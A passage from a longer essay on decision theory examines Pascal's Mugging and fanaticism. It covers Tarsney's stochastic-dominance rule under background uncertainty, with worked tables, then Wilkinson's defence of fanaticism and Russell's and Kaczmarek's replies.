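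Most theorists treat this as one requirement of rationality among several. Tarsney proposes that it is the only one, so an agent may choose any option that no available alternative dominates. Someone offered $100 or a ticket to the St Petersburg game may take either. But she may not choose the ordinary game over a version in which every prize is a dollar larger.

Pascal may also keep his wallet, because neither option dominates the other, whatever the mugger promises. Keeping it guarantees him at least 1 Util. Paying gives him some chance of 10¹⁸ Utils, which he wouldn't otherwise have, but almost certainly leaves him with nothing.

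However, the rule so far protects Pascal only by requiring almost nothing of anyone, and the same reasoning permits absurd choices. A rescuer who could choose a 0.5 probability of saving 1,000 lives may instead choose a 0.51 probability of saving 10, because that gives her a slightly better chance of saving anyone.

### What the rest of the world adds

The rescuer's choice looks different if she cares about the total value in the world, because she is very unsure what that total is. Tarsney separates what an option itself yields from the background, the part of the total that her choice doesn't affect. He compares her to a young woman who is choosing a pension fund but ultimately cares about her wealth at 65. That wealth depends on the fund and on everything else she will own by then.

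Suppose an agent must choose between a sure gain of 1 and a gamble that yields *V* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. Take any level of total value. The sure gain lifts the total to that level if the background falls short of it by 1 or less. The gamble lifts it there if the gamble pays off and the background falls short by *V* or less. So the gamble dominates if, at every level,

*p* × (chance of falling short by *V* or less) ≥ (chance of falling short by 1 or less)

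and the left side is greater at some level. If the agent knew the background exactly, this would fail for any *p* below 1. But if she thought all amounts over a very wide range were about equally likely, the first chance in brackets would be about *V* times the second. The condition would then be roughly that *p* × *V* is at least 1, which is what expected-value reasoning requires.

For a worked example, suppose her uncertainty about the background follows a Laplace distribution, also known as a two-sided exponential. It has a peak in the middle, and the probability density falls by the same proportion with each step away from the peak. The scale, *s*, is the distance over which the density falls to about 37 per cent of its earlier value. With a peak at zero and *s* = 10, a sure gain of 1 compares with an even chance of 4 or nothing as follows:

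| Total value of at least | Chance with the sure 1 | Chance with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| 0 | 54.8% | 58.2% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 54.1% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 8.4% |

The gamble does better at every other level too. The comparison is least favourable to it at levels below the peak, where 9.5 per cent of all the probability below a given level lies within 1 of it and 33 per cent lies within 4. Even there the gamble does better, because half of 33 per cent is more than 9.5 per cent.

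Tarsney explains the intuition with a Methuselah who is the only sentient being who will ever exist. He can have 100 happy years for certain, or a 10 per cent chance of 1,500. If nothing else affects how long he lives, he may reasonably prefer the certainty. But if a magic box will also add or subtract a random number of happy years, often in the thousands, the safe option no longer guarantees him 100 years. The gamble then gives him a better chance of getting at least 100 years, and of reaching any other total he might care about.

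### A cut-off that nobody chose

However large a prize *V* the mugger offers, the gamble raises the chance of reaching a given total by at most *p* times the probability that the background lies below that total. For totals below the peak of a Laplace distribution, the sure gain raises that chance by 1 − e^(−1/*s*) times the same probability. The gamble therefore can't dominate unless *p* is at least 1 − e^(−1/*s*), which is about 0.095 when *s* is 10.

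| Prize *V* | Chance at which the gamble's expected value equals 1 | Chance needed for dominance, *s* = 10 | Chance needed for dominance, *s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.5003 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.289 | 0.2504 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0952 | 0.0105 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0952 | 0.0010 |

Dominance and expected value almost agree for small prizes but diverge for large ones. When *s* is 10, a mugger gains practically nothing by raising his offer from 100 to 10¹⁸. The cut-off falls as the agent's uncertainty grows, and it is close to 1/*s* for large *s*.

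Tarsney proves two general results of this kind. He assumes that the background value is independent of the agent's choice and its outcome, that total value is the sum of the background value and the choice's payoff, and that the tails of her uncertainty about the background fall off no faster than those of a Laplace distribution. Then any option with a higher expected value becomes dominant if the background uncertainty is wide enough. But for any given width, a gamble can't become dominant through a chance below a certain size, however large the prize.

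His own figures use a Laplace distribution that puts 95 per cent of the probability between 500 lives lost and 500 lives saved. An option has an even chance of causing one death and a probability *p* of saving two people. It beats doing nothing in expected value if *p* is above 0.25, and dominates doing nothing if *p* is above about 0.25226. If it might save 2,000 people instead of two, the thresholds are 0.00025 and about 0.0030, so dominance requires a probability more than ten times as high as expected value does.

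Someone who counts all the value in the universe should be far less certain than this. Tarsney suggests that the middle half of her probability distribution should span at least the value of a billion lives. A long shot then can't dominate saving one life for certain if its chance of success is below some cut-off, probably no greater than one in a billion. This is presumably the threshold Hampton attributes to him. If the chance were 10⁻³⁰ and the prize 10⁵² lives, the long shot would save 10²² lives in expectation, but she could still choose to save the one life.

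This threshold depends on what the agent would give up, unlike the ones Buffon and Monton stipulated. If the agent would give up twice as much, the threshold roughly doubles. It also applies to all the good outcomes together, so nobody can change the verdict by dividing ten happy years into a million slightly different versions.

### Crossing the road and paying the mugger

The rule gives the ordinary verdict in some everyday cases. Suppose a woman cares only about her own life, and her background uncertainty has a scale of 10,000 happy days. Looking both ways before she crosses a road takes two seconds and removes a chance of an injury that would deprive her of 5,000 happy days. The same formula, applied to losses, implies that looking dominates not looking if that chance is above about 6 in a billion. The actual risk is about 8 in a million, so the rule requires her to look. Similarly,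 if voting costs $20 of your time and has a one in 10 million chance of bringing $10 billion in benefits, it dominates staying at home when your uncertainty about the public good has a scale of more than about $200 million.

If Pascal also cares only about his own life and has the same scale, he isn't required to give up a happy day for any chance below about one in 10,000. The mugger's offer has a chance of only 10⁻¹⁶, so Pascal isn't required to accept it, however much the mugger promises.

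Pascal is less safe if he cares about everyone. At 20,000 days to a life, a scale of a billion lives is 2 × 10¹³ happy days. The cut-off is then about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, and he may still keep his wallet. But if the scale is above about 10¹⁶ days, or half a trillion lives, paying Bostrom's mugger dominates refusing. Tarsney thinks the real scale should be much larger than a billion lives, so an impartial Pascal may well have to pay.

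Tarsney anticipates results like this and calls them "not a *reductio* but rather an unexpected and practically important discovery". He has a point, because in that case refusing would give Pascal a lower chance of reaching any given level of total value, and his dislike of long shots is a weak reason to accept that. But the rule then does not protect him from this mugger.

A mugger can also succeed by asking for less. For a vast prize, the agent must give up anything worth up to about *p* × *s*, the probability of the prize times the scale. In Tarsney's example for Pascal's Wager, an agent with a 1 per cent chance of an infinite reward and a scale of 1,000 must be willing to give up something worth slightly more than 10. With a scale of a billion lives, Pascal must give Bostrom's mugger money worth up to about 0.002 of a happy day, or three minutes. If 10 livres are worth a day, that is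 a fiftieth of a livre. A larger promise doesn't raise this amount.

### How much depends on the tails

The results require a background distribution whose tails don't fall off too quickly. Suppose the background follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. The even chance of 4 is still more likely than the sure 1 to bring the total up to nearly any given level, but it is less likely to do so for levels more than about six standard deviations below the mean. The total has only about a one in a billion chance of being that low, yet this is enough to prevent dominance. A wider normal distribution moves the failure further out but doesn't remove it. So whether rationality requires an ordinary gamble can depend on how the agent spreads her belief over outcomes she considers almost impossible, which is awkward for a proposal meant to limit the influence of tiny probabilities.

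Tarsney gives three reasons for believing in heavier tails. First, with thin tails, the agent would have to consider one total far more probable than another just one unit away, in a range where she has no evidence for either. Second, the amount of value depends partly on the size of the universe, and cosmologists know of no upper limit on that size, even if it is finite. Third, if she gives some credence to a heavy-tailed distribution, its tails will dominate her average of the possible distributions far from the centre. The third reason is the most persuasive, because rejecting it would require certainty that every heavy-tailed distribution is wrong.

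Once the tails are heavy enough, their exact shape matters less. Tarsney repeats his calculation with a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, and keeps the same 95 per cent range. The cut-off for saving two people rises only from about 0.252 to 0.260, while the cut-off for saving 2,000 roughly triples, from 0.0030 to 0.0095. The change for long shots could matter in a close case, but not in Pascal's Mugging.

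The mugging doesn't fit these assumptions well. If the man is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, the universe probably contains much more value than Pascal thought, so the background value isn't independent of whether paying works. There would still be a cut-off, because paying can't raise the chance of reaching any given level of value by more than the chance that the mugger delivers, but the exact figures would change. And if the universe contains infinite value, the calculation needs a way to compare infinite totals, which Tarsney doesn't claim to have.

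It may also seem strange that beings in distant galaxies can affect what you ought to do here. Distant lives caused a similar problem for limited utility, but under the dominance rule they can require you to choose an option only if it has a higher expected value.

### Not required to pay, or required not to pay?

Below the cut-off, the rule permits Pascal either to refuse or to pay. Many people think paying would be a mistake. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, treats the claim that paying is a mistake as a separate one that needs its own argument. He treats fanaticism as a claim about what rationality requires. Anti-fanaticism is the opposite requirement, that for some goods and some chances you must refuse. You can reject both and hold that either choice is permissible.

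Tarsney argues that people who object to fanaticism about small probabilities should also object to it when the probabilities are large but change only slightly. A vote, for example, raises a candidate's chance of winning from, say, 50 per cent to very slightly more, not from zero to slightly above zero. If it is irrational to give up a sure benefit for a tiny chance of a vast one, it seems equally irrational to give it up for a tiny *increase* in a chance that was already large. Someone who rejects fanaticism in full generality therefore thinks that some sure improvement is always better than shifting some small amount of probability from any outcome to any other.

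This general view leads to a cycle. To keep the example short, suppose the sure improvement is one more happy year and the small amount of probability is one in three, which is unrealistically large. The three states below are equally likely.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| Option B | 1 year | 5 years | 5 years |
| Option C | 2 years | 2 years | 6 years |
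| Option D | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |

Each option adds a year in every state to the one above it, then takes away four years in one state. The anti-fanatic values the sure year more than a one-in-three chance of the four years, so she prefers B to A, C to B and D to C. But A gives four years for certain and D gives three, so she must also prefer A to D. With a threshold of one in a million, the same construction takes a million steps and leaves her with a million certain years instead of a million and one.

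The argument assumes only that there is always a better outcome, that a better outcome for certain beats a worse one for certain, and that preferences shouldn't form cycles. Tarsney admits that someone could reject the last assumption. If she ignored only differences below 10⁻¹⁵, her shortest cycle could have 10¹⁵ steps, and a swindler would have trouble leading her through it. He still thinks the assumption is too much to give up, and concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should hold that preferences that are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical can be rational.

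The argument doesn't rule out narrower anti-fanatical rules, but it shows how little they cover. Tail discounting failed to protect the woman who hoped for heaven, and for the same reason it can't protect an agent from a mugger who offers a tiny increase in a chance that is already large.

### The permissive view in full

*Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026), a short book in the Cambridge Elements series, develops this middle position. It first considers an argument for fanaticism that starts from individual people. Suppose a lottery machine picks one of a million numbers, and each number would bring a different thousand happy people into existence, so the world is certain to gain a thousand happy people. If the prizes are rearranged so that one number creates all billion people and the others create nobody, each possible person still has a one in a million chance of existing.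 If only each person's chances matter, a one in a million chance of a billion people is as good as a thousand people for certain.

Tarsney denies that only each person's chances matter. In his counterexample, a black hole will destroy the Earth, and humanity can build one of two spaceships. The first will work only if the universe is full of other civilisations, and the second only if we are alone. The two possibilities are equally likely, so everyone has the same chances with either ship. But it seems reasonable to prefer the second, because then some civilisation will very likely survive somewhere. He also shows that the principle about individual chances conflicts with a very weak dominance principle when a gamble has infinitely many outcomes.

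The book uses a money pump based on the St Petersburg game against fanatics, and the cycle against general anti-fanatics. It concludes that rationality rules out both extremes and permits a wide range of attitudes between them. You may maximise the expectation of any bounded utility function that assigns more utility to better outcomes. You may also have gaps in your preferences, so that you lack a preference between some long shots and some sure things.

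Background uncertainty narrows this range in practice. Tarsney compares spending $3,500 to save one life with spending it to reduce the risk of human extinction. He roughly estimates that the money would have between a one in 700 trillion and a one in 300 billion chance of securing an astronomically valuable future. The cut-off for dominance falls between these figures. He thinks reducing extinction risk probably dominates, in which case even people who dislike fanaticism should choose it. If the chance were much smaller, they would be free to save the one life instead.

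### Choosing when either option is allowed

A rule that permits Pascal either to accept or to refuse the mugger's offer can lose him money. Suppose he has no preference between his wallet and the mugger's promise, so he may hand over the wallet. The mugger then offers to cancel the deal and return the wallet with one livre missing, and Pascal may accept that too. Both choices are permissible, but together they leave him one livre poorer with nothing in return.

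Tarsney answers this by putting requirements on plans as well as on single choices. If Pascal gives up the wallet, he must intend not to swap the promise for anything plainly worse than the wallet. This resembles the resolve that Gustafsson rejects, but it is easier to accept here because the plan settles a choice on which Pascal had no preference, so he isn't acting against one. The protection is incomplete, since Tarsney believes but hasn't proved that this requirement stops every money pump of this kind, and he doesn't forbid Pascal to change his mind halfway. However, anyone whose preferences change can lose money in the same way.

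Whether this makes Pascal immune depends on what immunity means. Below the cut-off, the mugger is wrong to claim that a rational person *must* pay, and the reason is not specific to muggings. But a neighbour whose utility has an extremely high limit could hear the same offer, assign it the same probability, and pay without making any mistake.

Pascal also has to decide what to do, and the dominance rule doesn't settle that. If he adopted a limit on utility or discounted the tails, he would have to choose a number after all. The number would need less defence than before, because it would describe his own attitude to risk and not a standard that everyone must meet. He can say that he would rather be fairly sure of a decent result, and nobody can show him that this is irrational. The answer is less satisfying from an official who spends other people's money, since those people may not share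 her attitude and can ask why she acted on it.

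## Is it rational to pay after all?

Under the dominance rule, Pascal's neighbour could pay the mugger without making a mistake. A fanatic would go further and say that some promise is large enough to make paying the better choice. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) admits that fanaticism is deeply counterintuitive but argues that rejecting it has even stranger consequences. If Wilkinson is right, our conviction that Pascal should refuse may be wrong, and the search for a principled way to refuse may be a mistake.

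### Bed nets or positronium

Wilkinson starts with a choice between two charities to which you could give $2,000. The first hands out bed nets and will certainly prevent one death from malaria with your money. The second studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, positronium might one day support blissful minds that exist forever. There is a tiny chance that your donation, and only your donation, will lead to infinitely many such lives. Wilkinson calls this Dyson's Wager, because the physicist Freeman Dyson first suggested using positronium in this way.

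Under expected value theory, funding the research is better than buying the bed nets, even if the research has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of success and the nets would save a billion people. The same is true for any chance above zero if the number of future lives at stake is finite but large enough. Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive. He notes that the few philosophers who have accepted such verdicts mostly did so because expected value theory required it, so he looks for arguments that don't assume the theory.

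He assumes totalism, the view that an outcome's value is the total value of the lives in it, with no upper limit. His conclusion is therefore about which outcomes are morally better, whereas Bostrom's Pascal was considering how many happy days he himself would have.

### Can we trust our instincts about small chances?

Wilkinson argues that people's instincts about small probabilities are too poor to be strong evidence. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In a third, subjects wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss.

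These are clearly mistakes, but they don't show that ignoring one chance in 10 quadrillion is a mistake. They also cast doubt on some intuitions that support fanaticism. One of Wilkinson's arguments resembles the devil's series of trades and relies on the intuition that timidity is wrong even when the probability is already tiny. Wilkinson accepts that someone might find it easier to be timid than to become a fanatic, and he puts more weight on his other arguments.

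Wilkinson also answers two defences of ignoring small probabilities. One is Smith's argument that people can't measure probabilities exactly, so a rule that lets them ignore outcomes with zero probability must allow some margin of error. Wilkinson replies that a rule with this margin would need a further margin for the same reason. If you may ignore chances below one in a billion, you may also ignore those below two in a billion, then three in a billion, and eventually chances of any size.

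Monton's defence is that we live only once, so we can't expect our long shots to succeed. Wilkinson finds this reasonable when a choice affects only your own life. But how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and if they all take long shots, some will eventually succeed. If each long shot has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance, this would take about 10¹⁰⁰ independent attempts, although Wilkinson thinks the universe may well contain infinitely many decision-makers.

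### Multiplying the stakes

His next argument is about multiplying all the stakes by the same number. Suppose you would never give up 1,000 lives for a one in a million chance of saving a larger number, however large. Would you give up *one* life for a one in a million chance of saving some vast number?

You might prefer a one in a million chance of saving 10¹² lives to saving one life for certain, but prefer saving 1,000 lives for certain to a one in a million chance of saving 10¹⁵. The two choices have the same structure, since the second only multiplies the lives at stake by 1,000. Wilkinson thinks your preference shouldn't change between them, because each life is worth as much as any other and totalism provides no natural unit of value. He calls this principle Scale Independence.

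If you would refuse to give up even the smallest sure benefit, you avoid this problem but face another. Somewhere between one in a million and certainty, there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, where a prize at the lower probability, however large, is no better than a prize at the higher one, however small. You might have to say that a 50 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives is no better than a 50.00001 per cent chance of curing one headache.

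Limits on utility lead to the first problem, and probability thresholds lead to the second. An agent with bounded utility can reply that she never accepted Scale Independence, because she deliberately becomes more cautious as the stakes grow. She then has to explain that caution, but the argument doesn't show that she contradicts herself.

### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Philosophers first used the Egyptology objection against theories that judge the world by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. On such a theory, whether it is good to create a new person can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson uses a similar objection against people who reject fanaticism.

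He begins with what he calls Background Independence, the principle that adding the same known amount of value to every possible outcome shouldn't change how you rank your options. Someone who denies this might have to learn about ancient Egypt before choosing between two charities, even though neither charity can affect what happened there. The agent with bounded utility had the same problem with lives in a distant galaxy.

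Suppose a woman accepts Background Independence but rejects fanaticism. She wouldn't give up saving one life for certain to get a one in a million chance of saving any number of lives. But she cares about the total value in the world, and she doesn't know how much good and bad ancient Egypt contained. As in Tarsney's calculations, if she is uncertain enough about this background and the prize is large enough, the long shot stochastically dominates saving one life for certain. Her uncertainty is great enough if, for example, it follows a Cauchy distribution with half of its probability within a million lives of the middle. She must then take the long shot because she is uncertain about Egypt, though she could refuse it if she knew what had happened there.

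Wilkinson concedes that she may know enough about Egypt to rule out such a distribution. This seems likely, since a limited number of people lived there. Distant galaxies are a better example, because she knows much less about how many people they contain.

His Indology objection is about the ancient Indus Valley, whose civilisation lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE and which archaeologists understand less well. Suppose the woman could spend years on research and eventually learn exactly how much value its history contained. The argument goes like this:

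1. There is a long shot that she doesn't consider better than a certain good, however large its prize.
2. Adding a known amount of past value to both options doesn't change their ranking.
3. Whatever she learned about the Indus Valley, she would therefore still think that the long shot wasn't better.
4. While she is unsure about the Indus Valley, the long shot stochastically dominates the certain good, so it is better.
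5. An option can't be better if she knows that it wouldn't be better given any answer she might find.

These claims can't all be true. Wilkinson rejects the first and so accepts fanaticism. Otherwise, he says, the agent would have to keep choosing the long shot until she finished her research, even though she already knows what she would think afterwards.

### Russell's reply

The fifth claim is a problem for fanatics too. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, calls it Negative Reflection and shows that, given stochastic dominance, it implies that fanaticism is false.

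Fanaticism implies that some game like the St Petersburg game is better than any prize it can pay. This puts a fanatic in much the same position as Lin on her trip to Long Beach. Suppose the fanatic has a ticket to such a game and can swap it for a ticket to a separate game with slightly larger prizes. The new ticket is better by stochastic dominance, but she knows that once she learned what it paid, she would no longer think it better than the old one.

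Wilkinson's premises are therefore inconsistent with one another, so his argument can't establish fanaticism.

Russell also describes a smaller problem, for people who think that some goods are incomparable. Suppose neither a wilderness hike nor a one-person show is better than the other, and adding a sticker to the hike doesn't make it better than the show. One option gives you the hike and a sticker if a coin lands heads, and the show if it lands tails. Another gives you the show on heads and the hike on tails. The first is better by stochastic dominance, since it offers the same chances of the hike and the show, with a sticker added to the hike. But by Negative Reflection it isn't better, because it isn't better given either heads or tails. Russell would rather deny that goods can be incomparable, but he doesn't rely on that controversial view.

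A simpler Egyptology argument uses Separability, the principle that what happens elsewhere, even if you are uncertain about it, never affects which of your options is better. If only the number of happy lives matters, Separability and stochastic dominance together imply fanaticism. But Russell shows that the two principles also contradict each other.

Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, gives a short version of the proof. Ticket H lets you play the St Petersburg game if a coin lands heads and pays nothing if it lands tails. Ticket T does the reverse. The two tickets are equally good. Now suppose that people in a distant galaxy will receive whatever ticket H pays. By Separability, H and T should still be equally good for you to hold. These are the chances for the combined total:

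| Total happy lives | You hold H | You hold T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ½ | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | ½ |
| 4 | ¼ | ¼ |
| 8 | ⅛ | ⅛ |

The larger totals also have equal chances. Holding T is plainly better, so Separability fails. Wilkinson accepts that this makes the simple argument unsound but claims that a more careful Egyptology argument is still compelling.

### Weaker principles

Russell finds that weaker versions of these principles do support fanaticism. One is Separability restricted to gambles with finitely many outcomes, together with the assumption, which Russell calls Compensation, that a large enough gain in one place can always make up for a loss in another. But the reason for accepting the restricted principle seems to be that distant events are irrelevant, and this supports the general principle just as well. If a fanatic restricts it only because the general version would refute her, the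 restriction is as ad hoc as Pascal's second formula. She could reply that infinite gambles are a problem for nearly every theory, which is true but doesn't explain why distant events should matter in them.

Another argument replaces Negative Reflection with a version of the Sure Thing Principle that applies only to questions with finitely many possible answers. Together with stochastic dominance, Background Independence, Compensation and the assumption that some simple gambles are comparable, this principle implies fanaticism about good outcomes, bad outcomes or both.

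Russell gives an example in which a world with *n* happy lives has a utility of −2⁻ⁿ. An empty world has a utility of −1, one happy life raises it to −½, and no number of happy lives raises it to 0. An agent with this function satisfies Background Independence and can refuse any sufficiently unlikely promise. But to include miserable lives, she has to continue the same curve downwards. One miserable life then has a utility of −2, two have −4, and there is no lower limit. She would consider a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 54 miserable lives worse than one miserable life for certain. She could turn away Bostrom's mugger, but threats like those Yudkowsky's mugger makes would still work on her.

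If we keep stochastic dominance and transitivity, Russell thinks we have four broad options:

| Option | Cost |
|---|---|
| Keep Reflection and reject fanaticism | Either known facts about distant lives can decide a choice, or some losses in one place can't be made up for elsewhere |
| Reject Reflection but keep the Sure Thing Principle | The same costs, unless you accept fanaticism, and little reason to treat finite and infinite cases differently |
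| Reject both | You may regret choices whatever you learn, or be better off not knowing something, even in simple cases |
| Deny that all simple gambles are comparable | In many choices, neither option is better, nor are they equally good |

The last option resembles Tarsney's middle position. Russell calls that position's rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted" because it doesn't imply that refusing a long shot is better than taking it.

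He endorses neither fanaticism nor its rejection. Although the general principles count against fanaticism, their restricted versions support it, and every consistent view that results is strange. It once seemed that we had to accept fanaticism to keep an elegant theory, which added up lives and multiplied them by probabilities. In infinite cases that theory loses its elegance, while its rivals can keep some of the general principles. He thinks it is too early to be confident in any of these views.

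This leaves fanaticism coherent but undermines Wilkinson's claim that "the cure is worse than the disease". An agent has to accept at least one odd principle whether or not it pays.

### Would a fanatic hand over the wallet?

A reader of an online summary of Wilkinson's paper asked whether he would really give his wallet to someone who tried Pascal's Mugging on him. The reader assumed he wouldn't and wanted to know why.

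Fanaticism doesn't commit him to accepting any particular offer, because it doesn't fix how large a prize has to be. Another reader pointed out that this makes it weaker than maximising expected value. A fanatic who dislikes risk might refuse 10¹⁸ happy days at a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, although the expected value is 100 times the price. But risk aversion wouldn't protect him for long, because the mugger can keep promising more.

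Commenting online as HaydenW, Wilkinson gives two reasons why a fanatic might still refuse. First, he finds it at least somewhat plausible that a person should put a limit on the utility of their own life. Bostrom's Pascal could then turn down the happy days he is offered, though this reason wouldn't work if the mugger threatened other people. Second, the mugger is an agent trying to get something out of his victim. Wilkinson suspects that a richer theory of how agents should deal with each other would let an expected-value maximiser refuse, but he has no concrete proposal. The best argument of this kind was that refusing deters threats, and it depended on guesses about how the beings who make them would behave.

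He doesn't think a fanatic can justify refusing by arguing that the mugger would keep coming back, since a large enough threat outweighs even the loss of everything she will ever earn.

Kaczmarek argues more directly that fanatics may refuse to pay. He thinks both sides have wrongly assumed that anyone who accepts fanaticism must be vulnerable to muggers. His rule about models an agent hardly believes allows a fanatic to ignore the shifty man's spell but not the warlord's bet on snow. Raising the promise doesn't help the mugger, because one person can realistically do only so much. A large enough promise must involve something fantastic, so the fanatic may treat it as a lie.

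Kaczmarek admits that his principle relies on measuring the difference between possible worlds, and that how to do this is still unsettled. He also admits that the principle can permit a plainly worse choice. If two outlandish bets are equally likely to pay out and one pays twice as much, an agent may ignore the larger prize, count the smaller one, and choose the bet with the smaller prize. This can happen because the principle permits her to ignore outlandish prizes but doesn't require it.

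His proposal also fits badly with Wilkinson's reasons for being a fanatic. If the snow and the spell have the same chance of saving the same number of lives, stochastic dominance implies that the two offers are equally good, whatever the reason each chance is small. A fanatic persuaded by Wilkinson could say that she may pass up the better option when it is outlandish, but then she has to explain why, and why she shouldn't also pass up positronium research. If almost all her confidence is in models on which the universe has the wrong structure, Kaczmarek's principle lets her ignore that research too and give her $2,000 to the malaria charity. The principle also doesn't clearly protect her from Balfour's mugger, whose story about a plague and a brewery breaks no laws of nature.

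### What would a consistent payer do all day?

A fanatic who gives the mugger her wallet can't spend that money elsewhere, so she has to compare his offer with those of everyone else who offers a tiny chance of a vast good. If all the possible prizes are finite and she doesn't believe the mugger less as his promises grow, he can always make his offer the best one by promising more.

The mugger loses this advantage if some other use of the money has a chance of producing an infinite good, as positronium research might. A fanatic prefers any chance of an infinite good to the certainty of any finite one, and so also to a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of what the mugger has promised. Bostrom's mugger insisted that his powers were strictly finite, so a fanatical Pascal would give the money to a physics laboratory instead, even if the mugger raised his offer to 3^^^^3 days.

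The mugger could respond by promising an infinite reward, or point out that there is a tiny chance of one anyway. If both options might bring the same infinite good, it seems sensible to choose the likelier one, as with Duncan's black and white marbles. The fanatic then has to compare the evidence for each option, and a stranger who needs her wallet probably has worse evidence than researchers whose physics other people can check. This is a good reason to refuse him, and it doesn't depend on recognising a mugging.

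But the same reasoning affects everything else she does. She can't give to the malaria charity either, even if it could save a billion people, unless its work also improves the chance of an infinite good. She can still eat, sleep and earn a living, because doing so makes her more useful, but she can't take an evening off just because she would enjoy it.

In Russell's paper, Kayla has a cough that is very likely caused by an allergy. She misses her mother's birthday party because she might have COVID-19 and give it to her grandfather. Most people would understand this choice. A consistent fanatic in her place would first have to ask whether going to the party could change the chance of infinitely many blissful lives by one part in 10¹⁰⁰. If it could, that would decide whether she should go. Her grandfather's health would matter only if that chance were the same either way, or through its own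 effect on that chance.

She would also have to consider how each choice might backfire. HaydenW says a fanatic should first do her research and give each harmful possibility an appropriate probability. He thinks it is fine to act on fanaticism after that, but admits that in practice this is "an enormous 'if'". If positronium could support endless bliss, it could presumably support endless misery too. She would need to know which was more likely, and how much her $2,000 would change the probability of each. If she can't tell, she again has to decide whether opposite possibilities cancel. Under de Blanc's assumptions, neither funding the research nor paying the mugger would even have a defined expected utility.
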